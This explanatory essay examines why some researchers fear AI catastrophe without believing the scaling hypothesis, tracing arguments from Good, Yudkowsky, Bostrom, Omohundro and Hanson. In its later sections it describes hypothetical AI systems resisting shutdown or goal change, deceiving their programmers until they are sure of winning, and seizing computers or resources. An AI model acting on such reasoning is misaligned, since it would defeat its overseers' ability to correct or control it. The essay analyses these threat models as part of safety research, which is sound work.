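# Concern about AI catastrophe without belief in the scaling hypothesis

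## What the scaling hypothesis says and what the warnings say

Some researchers who think that advanced AI could end in catastrophe do not expect it to come from making today's systems larger. One is Stuart Russell, who teaches computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig. He said in Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away* that he has "never bought into the scaling argument". In February 2026 he told Amitabh Sinha, in *75 per cent chance Artificial General Intelligence will not succeed*, that the AI companies' present effort to match human abilities has about a 75 per cent chance of failing on technical grounds. He added that success would be "even more scary", because people would lose a conflict with a machine they could not control, much as he loses to a computer at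 chess.

A person can doubt the scaling hypothesis and still worry about AI catastrophe, because the hypothesis is about how somebody might build a very capable machine, while the warnings are about what would follow if somebody did.

### What the warnings claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can. Russell gave Sinha a stricter definition: a system that matches or exceeds people in every area, from chess to legislation and love letters. Forecasts of AGI depend a good deal on which definition the forecaster uses. Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work.

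Misalignment means a system pursues goals that differ from what its makers or users want. A weak misaligned system is mostly a nuisance. Russell says the danger comes from "a combination of misalignment and competence", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026).

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) is a recent version of the full warning from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long argued that superintelligence could cause human extinction. It argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong goals, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. To support the first claim, it cites the board game Go, where AI went within a year from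 never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.

None of these steps is about how the machine was built. The steps about goals may still depend on it, since a machine's goals could be easier to set with some methods than with others. Bensinger and colleagues allow for this when they make their forecast of extinction conditional on "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods".

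### A law about predicting text

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that present methods, given enough computing power, data and model size, will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) without a fundamentally new idea. A scaling doubter thinks this is probably false. In a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about three quarters of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, as TechFinitive reported in *Today's large language models may never be good enough*.

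The methods at issue are mainly those behind large language models. Engineers split a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then adjust a neural network's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss measures the network's prediction error. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token, averaged over the text and measured in nats. No network can reach a loss of zero, which would mean perfect prediction, because text is partly unpredictable.

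Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, working mostly at OpenAI, trained models that ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and plotted the loss of each. Where data was plentiful and training ran close to its end point, the loss *L* followed a simple power law in the number of parameters *N*:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

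For a model with one billion parameters, the ratio in the brackets is 88,000, and raising it to the power 0.076 gives a loss of about 2.38 nats. A model with that loss gives the right token a probability of about 9 per cent, as a geometric average. Doubling the model to two billion parameters multiplies the loss by 2 to the power −0.076, or 0.95, which lowers the loss to 2.25 nats and raises the probability to between 10 and 11 per cent. At ten billion parameters, which is beyond the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, the formula gives 1.99 nats.

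These gains are small for the resources they require. Halving the loss through size alone would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a similar law for computing power, with an exponent of 0.050, which means that halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the returns to size and data as a few per cent for each doubling.

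The regularity of the results impressed believers. The curves ran over many orders of magnitude without bending, and the shape of the network made little difference. A model with 6 layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a model with 48. That looks like evidence that size counts for more than clever design, although some design ideas, including the transformer, did matter. Kaplan and colleagues also tested an older kind of network, the LSTM, which did as well as the newer transformer on tokens early in a passage but fell behind on later ones.

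This law does not directly imply that scaling will produce general intelligence. It predicts loss, which is an average over text, but not which abilities come with each level of loss. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would improve results even on language tasks. The forecasting post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* had to project test scores separately, from the results of eight models of different sizes, because the loss curve does not show them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, argues in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) that predicting words is no measure of deep comprehension, and that the scaling laws are observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably did for computer chips.

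Kaplan and colleagues would have agreed with at least the second half of that. They wrote that the trends must eventually level off because natural language has some irreducible randomness. Their equations contradict each other at around a trillion parameters and 1.7 nats, though they thought these values could be off by about a factor of ten. They also had no solid theory of why the laws hold, so they had no good way to tell where the laws would fail. Five years later, *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still listed the reason for the power law as an open question.

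### The strong form of the hypothesis

Predicting AGI from falling loss requires the further premise that a network cannot keep getting better at predicting text without becoming generally intelligent. The writer Gwern Branwen stated this premise in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Branwen describes a strong form of the hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on everything in the data.

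Branwen traces a model's loss, measured in bits per character, as it trains. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers it to about 5, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. Learning which words go together brings it below 3, and at around 2 the model's sentences begin to make sense. People reach about 0.7 on the same task. Branwen argues that the remaining gap between a good model and a person consists of reasoning and knowledge of the world, such as knowing that ice cream in a freezer will not melt.

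Mistakes of this kind barely raise a model's average loss. Branwen gives the example of a sentence about a woman called Janelle, where a model that understands pronouns beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character. Most of what people mean by intelligence would then come with the last small reductions in loss.

A doubter can use the same arithmetic to argue that if understanding adds so little to the score, training may reward it too weakly for a network ever to acquire it. Branwen acknowledges this difficulty and lists several versions of it: the method might need more text than exists or impossibly large models, the architecture might stall, or the network might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. The premise concerns ideal prediction, and even a proof that perfect prediction requires understanding would not establish how much data or computation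 a network needs to reach it.

The evidence of GPT-3 persuaded Branwen. The model had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, and it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. This shows that scale can produce an unplanned ability, but it is weaker evidence about which abilities will come next. Branwen asked what a further fall in loss would bring and answered "I don't know". Two years later, in a follow-up called *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen judged that the hypothesis had held up.

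A sceptical reply from the same period, *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, lists continued improvement in loss as only the first step of the enthusiasts' argument. It forecast that larger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. That forecast has turned out to be a poor one. Russell, who also doubts scaling, told Sinha that GPT-4 could reason about things clearly not in its training data.

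Branwen also describes a weak scaling hypothesis, which he attributes to DeepMind as of 2020. It holds that researchers must still find the right algorithms, more or less one brain function at a time, and that each will then work better at larger scale. Anyone who holds this view is a scaling doubter, because they think new ideas are still needed. Yet Branwen thought DeepMind's programme might take only another decade or two if all went well.

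How many people count as doubters depends on what "present methods" includes. In 2020 scaling meant training larger models on more text, which is known as pre-training. Companies have since used computing power to let models work longer on each question. Marcus calls this "a new thing to try to scale", now that scaling pre-training no longer brings the gains it once did. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* argues that this plateau is not a major obstacle, because pre-training is only one part of development. A person can therefore reject the scaling hypothesis of 2020 and accept a broader one, and a short survey question will not always distinguish the two views.

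### Two questions in one estimate

By what route might AGI arrive, and what happens if it does? A rough estimate of the danger needs an answer to each. With every event dated to the same deadline, the estimate is:

**[P(scaling reaches AGI) + P(it does not) × P(another route does)] × P(catastrophe given AGI)**

The bracketed term is the chance of AGI by any route. The probability for "another route" applies only if scaling has not produced AGI by the deadline. The four people below are invented, and their numbers are illustrative.

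| | Scaling reaches AGI | Another route does, if scaling does not | AGI by any route | Catastrophe given AGI | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 70% | 40% | 82% | 20% | 16.4% |
| First doubter | 10% | 40% | 46% | 20% | 9.2% |
| Second doubter | 10% | 5% | 14.5% | 20% | 2.9% |
| Third doubter | 10% | 40% | 46% | 50% | 23% |

For the believer, the chance of AGI is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.40, or 0.82, and a fifth of that is 16.4 per cent. The first doubter differs only about scaling and ends at 9.2 per cent. All else equal, doubt about scaling lowers the estimate, but by less than the gap between 70 and 10 might suggest, because AGI could still arrive by the other route.

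The second doubter thinks that other routes to AGI are also remote, and so sees little risk of catastrophe by the deadline. The third agrees with the first about when and how AGI might come but thinks it more likely to cause a catastrophe, and so gives a higher estimate than the believer. A doubter whose first two numbers are 10 and 40 per cent gives a higher estimate than the believer if they put the chance of catastrophe given AGI above about 36 per cent.

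Much therefore depends on the chance of another route, which people often leave unstated. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander disputes the argument that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far off to matter. He applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the remaining wait tends to be as long as the wait so far. The transformer dates from 2017, nine years before he wrote, so he expects an advance of that size in about nine more years, with a 25 per cent chance of one within three. The same rule gives a 40 per cent chance within six years, which matches the first doubter's figure.

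This is thin evidence for any particular number. The rule uses only elapsed time, and it estimates when a new idea will arrive, which would still leave work to do before AGI. Russell thinks that several major breakthroughs are missing, and several take longer than one. Alexander replies to part of this that the slow stage after the transformer was building large computers, which now exist, so a laboratory with a promising new method could train it at full size almost at once. If so, the money spent on scaling has also raised the chance of reaching AGI by a new method, even if scaling itself fails. Still, the argument shows that "AGI is far away" does not follow from "scaling will not work" and needs its own defence.

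The formula also uses the same chance of catastrophe for every kind of AGI. Someone might think that a machine trained on human text would be fairly easy to control and that a machine built on some unknown principle would not. Suppose the first doubter still puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent for AGI that comes from scaling, but at 50 per cent for AGI from another route. The estimate is then 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 20 per cent, which is again higher than the believer's.

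The formula covers only catastrophe that comes through AGI. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell says that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill everyone but lacked the expertise, and that AI systems can increasingly supply it. A system well short of AGI might be enough for such an attack, and that risk would need a separate calculation.

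## Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom: danger from a machine built on new insights, 1965–2014

### Good's argument, step by step

The case for worrying about superintelligence is older than the methods that companies now scale. In 1951 Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that people should expect them to take control, as Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, recounts. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, supplied a mechanism. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that it would set off an "intelligence explosion" and would be the last invention people ever needed to make. The argument runs as follows:

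1. Somebody builds an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine does it better than any person.
3. People designed this machine, so a better designer could design a better one.
4. The better machine is a better designer in turn, and the process repeats until machines have left human intelligence far behind.

None of these steps specifies a method or an amount of hardware. The argument applies equally whether engineers write the machine's rules by hand, copy a brain or train a network on text, as long as the result meets Good's definition.

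Steps 3 and 4 are weaker than they look. Good compared the machine with "any man", but large groups of people design computers, and a machine that outperforms each person might not outperform the whole group. Step 4 also requires the gains to continue, but Good simply wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The philosopher David Chalmers called this requirement the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Suppose each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before. After 25 generations, the machines are almost 11 times as intelligent as the first. If each gain is instead half the previous one (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point, and there is no explosion.

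Chalmers also required the method to be extendible, meaning that its users can improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having a child produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents cannot refine the procedure to produce a child ten times as clever. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who wrote for MIRI, adopted this condition and otherwise assumed as little as they could, leaving open the computing architecture and whether the machine would be conscious. Many different methods could meet the condition, including one that improves with scale.

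Good's argument did not depend on a particular method of building the machine, but he thought designers would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both. He guessed that the machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and, in a passage quoted in organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, reasoned that it would need to be "ultraparallel", with a great many parts working at once. He expected it to be very expensive. The guesses about circuitry and cost fit today's large neural networks fairly well, but believers in scaling deny that understanding has to come first. Good also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

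Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He raises the danger in a condition that people often drop when they quote him. People can stop inventing after this machine only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", as quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that he suspected "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction".

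### Moore's law in the early essays

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, in 2000, and the institute built its public case on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with that idea. Yudkowsky's first essays, however, relied on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, and roughly the speed of computers with it, doubles about every two years.

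Yudkowsky's *Staring Into the Singularity* (1996) supposed that computers would one day match human researchers and take over the work of making faster computers. Each doubling of speed would then take two years of the machines' own time, so by the calendar the first would take two years, the next one year, then six months, then three. These intervals add up to four years, so computer power "goes to infinity" four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence. Leitl (1996) quoted this passage on a mailing list and disputed it, replying that chips were already near saturation and that memory bandwidth was hardly rising. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, quoted a version of the essay that dated human-equivalent computers to around 2035. A later version, which the blogger Papworth quoted in 2005, gave 2021 for the singularity itself.

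These essays were not yet warnings. When Yudkowsky (1996) announced the first one, he summed up its advice as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

The economist Robin Hanson challenged the calculation in September 1998, and Yudkowsky (1998) largely withdrew it in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*. He wrote that the scenario illustrated positive feedback but was not plausible as a forecast, partly because it counted only speed and ignored improvements in intelligence. Hanson (1998) replied that the scenario was still by far the most technical argument about timing on Yudkowsky's web pages.

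Yudkowsky replaced it with a claim about insight. He thought that with computing power equal to one human brain and a project the size of the Manhattan Project, he could produce an intelligence with superhuman scientific abilities within five years. With much less computing power it might take ten, but he thought a substantial fraction of the Internet as it then stood would be enough. On this view, the world already had enough hardware by 1996 but lacked a design. His evidence was his confidence in his own ability, which is weak support. He has since written on his website that he considers everything he produced up to 2002 "completely obsolete".

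Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who later founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also used Moore's law in the 1990s, but he treated hardware and software separately. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. He estimated that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹². If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best machines would reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024.

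Bostrom looked to neuroscience for the software. Engineers at the time mostly trained neural networks by backpropagation, which traces an error at the output back through the network and adjusts each connection accordingly. Bostrom wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". He expected researchers to discover the brain's own learning rules, of which there might be as few as two or three, and he expected powerful hardware to matter once somebody had found a better rule. He was wrong about backpropagation. It improved a great deal once powerful hardware arrived, and engineers now use it to train networks with many billions of parameters.

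### Understanding and brute force

Yudkowsky had changed his position by the time he wrote *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), in which he asked how to build a machine that would benefit people and not harm them, and stressed that the harm from failing could be arbitrarily large. He expected AI to pass the human level quickly because it could improve itself, its owners could add hardware, and transistors switch faster than neurons fire. Extra computing power was therefore one reason among several, and most of the book was about how to design the machine's goals.

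One example Yudkowsky raised there has stayed in use for many years. A sceptic might imagine asking an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and the AI killing everybody by converting the whole solar system into computers to work on it. Yudkowsky answered that people can tell at once that this outcome is bad, so a machine that fully understood how they make such judgements could tell as well. But a machine can know what people would object to without acting on that knowledge, and he spent the following years on this problem.

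In an essay called *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) separated his view from forecasts that extrapolate hardware. He described three schools:

- **Accelerating Change**, which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In its strong form, technology follows smooth curves, and a forecaster can read off them roughly when AI will arrive.
- **The Event Horizon**, from the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. Nobody can predict what minds smarter than human ones will do.
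- **The Intelligence Explosion**, from Good and Yudkowsky himself. Smarter minds build still smarter minds, and each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size.

The strong forms of these schools contradict one another. Human engineers working at human speed produced Moore's law, so extending the curve to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the new minds won't change the pace of chip design. Readers still often conflated the schools. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer admitted that an earlier conversation had gone badly because he had mistaken Yudkowsky for a follower of Kurzweil.

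Yudkowsky gave his fullest account of insight and hardware in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), a chapter published in an Oxford collection in 2008 and later cited in Russell and Norvig's textbook. He argued that the better the computers, the less their users need to understand to build an AI, so AI has no fixed minimum hardware requirement. Natural selection is the extreme case, because it produced human intelligence through an enormous amount of trial and error with no understanding at all.

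Yudkowsky did not rule out brute force, but he thought it would be a bad way to succeed. More computing power makes a mind easier to build, he argued, but does not obviously help make it safe. He thought that as computers improved, someone would be more likely to build a working AI by combining techniques they did not understand. A reader in 2006 could accept all of this and hold any opinion about whether scaling would lead to AI.

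In the chapter, Yudkowsky also explained why progress might look sudden. He argued that a slow-witted person and Einstein, whom people picture at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, are close together on any scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees. An AI could spend years far below the human range, drawing little notice, and then cross it quickly. It could also gain a lot of hardware at once, for example by taking over computers on the Internet. He warned against judging the speed of a finished AI by the speed of AI research. Physicists took years to build the first nuclear reactor, but they could not have predicted from that how fast the reaction inside it would grow.

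The first of these points is about how observers perceive progress, so it also holds if improvement is gradual. The others depend on how much a system gains from extra hardware or from its own redesign, which nobody could measure in 2006.

### Goals that intelligence does not correct

Good stipulated that the machine must be "docile", but did not explain why a very capable machine might do something dangerous. Two later arguments offered an explanation.

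The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and repeated it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Muehlhauser and Salamon similarly define it as the power to reach one's goals divided by the resources used. Suppose a program lists possible plans, predicts the result of each, scores the results and carries out the plan with the highest score. Its designers can make it more intelligent by letting it consider more plans or predict more accurately. Neither change affects the scoring rule, so a program that scores results by the number of paperclips produced would get better at producing paperclips.

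Some philosophers reply that a sufficiently rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom answered that the danger requires only intelligence in his narrower sense. A machine that plans superbly and ignores morality might count as irrational by some philosophical standard, but it could still outwit everybody. The thesis includes the word "almost" because he allowed exceptions. For example, a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal.

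The thesis is only about what is possible. Which goals a machine will have, and how likely bad ones are, depends on how its makers build it. In the program above, somebody writes the scoring rule. When engineers train a neural network, they choose a score to use in training, but nobody writes down the goals, if any, that the finished network pursues.

The other argument is instrumental convergence: most final goals give a capable system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made the case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and claimed that it held for sufficiently advanced systems of any design. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Its reasons build up like this:

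- If somebody switches the robot off, it plays no more chess, so it has reason to prevent that.
- If somebody changes its goal to something else, its future self will play less chess, so it has reason to keep the goal it has.
- A better program and more computers would help it play better, so it has reason to improve itself and to obtain computers, including other people's.

None of this requires anyone to program in a fear of death or a love of power. Yudkowsky illustrated the point about goals with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he knows he would then kill them. Bostrom's 2012 paper gave a similar list of instrumental goals and added perfecting technology.

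A system that reasons in this way also has a motive to hide its reasoning. Econlib (2016) published several of Yudkowsky's theses with replies from the economist Bryan Caplan, a sceptic about AI catastrophe. In one thesis, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips would try to persuade its programmers that it is friendly, and would show no sign of its real goal until it was nearly certain of winning. Caplan replied "Agree". Worriers and sceptics often disagree about something other than this step.

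Omohundro's phrase "any design" is too broad. The chess robot plans over a long future, and more is always better for it. A system that cared only about its next move would gain little from long-term self-protection, and a system whose goal was to be switched off would have reason not to protect itself. Even a machine with a reason to protect itself may not act on it, depending on what else it cares about and whether it can find a plan that works. For the argument to apply, someone who expects AGI to come from an unknown method therefore has to assume that the method will produce something that plans towards lasting goals. Omohundro and Bostrom found this assumption natural because people want AI to get things done.

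### How fast the explosion would go

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* set out a relation for the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Intelligence (*I*) grows at a rate equal to optimization power (*O*) divided by recalcitrance (*R*), or dI/dt = O/R.

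At first people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system begins to contribute most of it. Beyond the crossover, it is reasonable to suppose that effort grows in proportion to intelligence, so O = cI for some constant *c*, and how intelligence grows then depends on *R*.

If recalcitrance is constant, R = k, then dI/dt = (c/k)I. The system grows faster the more intelligent it already is, which gives exponential growth:

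$$I(t) = I_0\, e^{(c/k)t}$$

If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, R = kI, the two factors of *I* cancel. The rate of change is just c/k, and growth is linear:

$$I(t) = I_0 + (c/k)\,t$$

Suppose the system's intelligence starts at 1 and c/k is 0.1 a month. With constant recalcitrance, intelligence doubles about every seven months and reaches 10 after about 23 months. With rising recalcitrance, it grows linearly, reaching 2 after ten months and 10 after 90 months. The system contributes more effort as it improves in both cases, but when recalcitrance rises, the added difficulty exactly offsets the added effort.

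Recalcitrance might also fall as the system improves. If it is proportional to 1/*I*, the rate of change is proportional to the square of intelligence, and the formula reaches infinity after ten months. Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation has this form, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. Physical limits would stop a real machine from reaching infinity, but it could still improve very quickly before it hit them.

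The relation is more useful for stating a disagreement than for settling it, because nobody has a unit of intelligence in which to measure either side. In practice, recalcitrance is whatever value makes the equation balance. But a forecaster who uses the relation has to say how the difficulty of further improvement changes as systems improve, and why. Steven Byrnes later used it in this way for a brain-like AGI. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* breaks the process down further, into improvements in software, chip design and chip production. The software feedback loop has the shortest delays, because building a new chip factory takes far longer than training a new model.

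Bostrom thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, might be low around the human level. One of his reasons was that programmers might have almost everything they need for AGI but still lack one conceptual breakthrough. The AI would stay well below the human level even as other parts of the work progressed and computers got faster. When somebody found the missing idea, everything else would already be in place, and the system might jump from below the human range to far above it. Bostrom used the term "hardware overhang" for the computing power available at that moment, which could immediately run a better version of the system or very many copies of it.

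On this argument, doubt about scaling makes a sudden takeoff more likely. People would see AGI approaching if it came from steadily larger models, but they may see very little before it arrives if it comes from a missing idea. The large computers already exist, as Scott Alexander points out, which adds to the overhang. But Bostrom's example depends on there being only one missing idea. If there are many, each would bring a smaller gain, as Hanson had argued in 2008.

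### The debate with Hanson

Yudkowsky argued about takeoff with Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University, for several weeks in late 2008 on a blog they shared. Both expected machine intelligence to transform the world, but they disagreed about whether one project could get far ahead of the others by improving its own system. MIRI collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013); "foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden takeoff.

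Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool. It plans to develop tools that help improve one another, keep the improvements secret, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Then he gave a real case that came close to UberTool. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team had shown the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood early which tools would matter, and the tools did help their makers. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed without becoming radically productive, even at improving its own tools.

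Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool needs "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually build up in a large community of makers and users. A small team cannot produce them all, so it gains more by trading and copying than by working alone. He then listed factors that affect how far the best competitor in any field gets ahead. A lead grows when design is what he called lumpy, meaning that quality depends on a few crucial choices, and shrinks when rivals can learn from one another's work or need one another's products. Hanson thought that information had leaked more and more freely since the first living things eliminated their rivals, and that this was why farming and industry had spread without one group taking everything.

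Yudkowsky accepted the factors and added one he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools helped people work but left their brains unchanged, whereas an AI that rewrote its own program would be improving the system that made the improvements. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs would have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

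Engelbart's case is good evidence against a general rule that tools which improve tools lead to takeover. It is weaker evidence about AI, because Yudkowsky's claim is about a mind redesigning itself, which Engelbart could not do. But there was no example of this either, so Yudkowsky had to reason from evolution, which made brains larger but did not let them redesign themselves.

Hanson also expected machine intelligence to come from a different source, brain emulation. Somebody would scan a human brain in fine detail, model how each type of cell responds to its signals, and run the whole model on a computer. If the scan and the cell models are good enough, the result behaves like the person. Nobody needs to understand how thought works, because the copy preserves the brain's arrangement. This route requires great advances in scanning and cell biology, but neither the scaling of present methods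 nor an insight into intelligence. The emulations would also begin with roughly human goals, which makes the paperclip example much less persuasive.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson expected machine intelligence to bring a larger change than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In his model, owners can copy skilled workers as easily as they buy computers, and output doubles within months. But the growth comes from the whole economy, in which many firms own these emulated workers and sell to one another. Laws, markets and rivals still limit what each firm can do, whereas in Yudkowsky's scenario the goals of one system could decide the outcome.

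Yudkowsky (2013) returned to the dispute in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and tried to put it in terms of returns on investment. He asked how much further improvement a system gets when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He borrowed a quantity from nuclear physics, the multiplication factor *k*, which is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The first reactor, at the University of Chicago in December 1942, ran at a *k* of 1.0006. Because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived with a delay, its output doubled only every two minutes, which gave Enrico Fermi time to shut it down. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the prompt (undelayed) neutrons alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky used the reactor to show how a small difference in returns or delays can determine whether people can control a process, and he said explicitly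 that he was not arguing by analogy.

He then described three possibilities for AI, each with an argument behind it:

| Returns on self-improvement | Argument | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *k* below 1, "intelligence fizzle" | Most problems need exponentially more computing for each further step in performance | AI adds little, and life goes on much as before |
| *k* slightly above 1, "intelligence combustion" | Clever people have reinvested their discoveries for centuries, and growth has stayed roughly exponential | The economy speeds up gradually, to a doubling in months |
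| *k* well above 1, "intelligence explosion" | People have never been able to reinvest in their own brains, and an AI could | One system pulls far ahead |

Yudkowsky attributed the middle view roughly to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it. He held the last view himself.

Self-improvement would fizzle if work *w* spent on it returned only the natural logarithm of *w*. A million units of work would return 13.8 units. If the system reinvested those, it would have 1,000,013.8 units to spend, but the return would be the same to several decimal places, so reinvestment would achieve almost nothing. The scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues later measured are somewhat similar, but they concern a fixed method, and Yudkowsky was asking about a system that could change its method.

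His main evidence against the fizzle came from human ancestry. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, yet the later step produced large gains in real-world ability. If intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, he argued, the later step should have taken much longer. He called this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. One difficulty is that evolution and engineering face different obstacles, so a step that was easy for one may be hard for the other. Another is that much of the gain in human power came from language and accumulated culture, which fits Hanson's picture of many people sharing small discoveries at least as well as his own.

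In Yudkowsky's illustration of an intelligence explosion, an AI rewrites its software or steals access to much more hardware, becomes intelligent enough to predict the structures of proteins, and then orders custom proteins by email to build molecular machines. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised system that could do nothing else in the story, predicted the structures of many proteins with high accuracy, well before anybody had a general system. The scenario does not depend on a general system gaining this ability first, but AlphaFold fits better with Hanson's expectation that abilities arrive separately and spread.

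The paper ends with an open problem. Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down its assumed curve of returns, so that historical evidence could rule out some of the curves.

### Research for a machine that nobody could build

If one system may pull ahead suddenly, its makers need to get its goals right beforehand. MIRI therefore started work on safety before anybody knew how to build such a machine. Because its researchers had no machine to experiment on and did not want results that applied to only one design, they turned to mathematics. They studied an idealised agent with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected number.

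Yudkowsky had said he wanted a formal theory of how a mind would modify itself, including the part that does the modifying. In 2013, he and Marcello Herreshoff found an obstacle. Suppose an agent builds a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe, and the successor also acts on proofs. The agent then has to trust that whatever the successor proves is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove this in general about itself. By this simple method, the agent can approve successors that reason in a weaker system than its own, but not ones that reason in an equally strong system. The result holds for any such agent, whatever its hardware.

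*Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, is about the more practical problem of making an AI corrigible, meaning that it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. Instrumental convergence suggests that most agents would resist. The paper's goal is a utility function that makes an agent shut down when somebody presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press. Any machines the agent builds should also obey the button.

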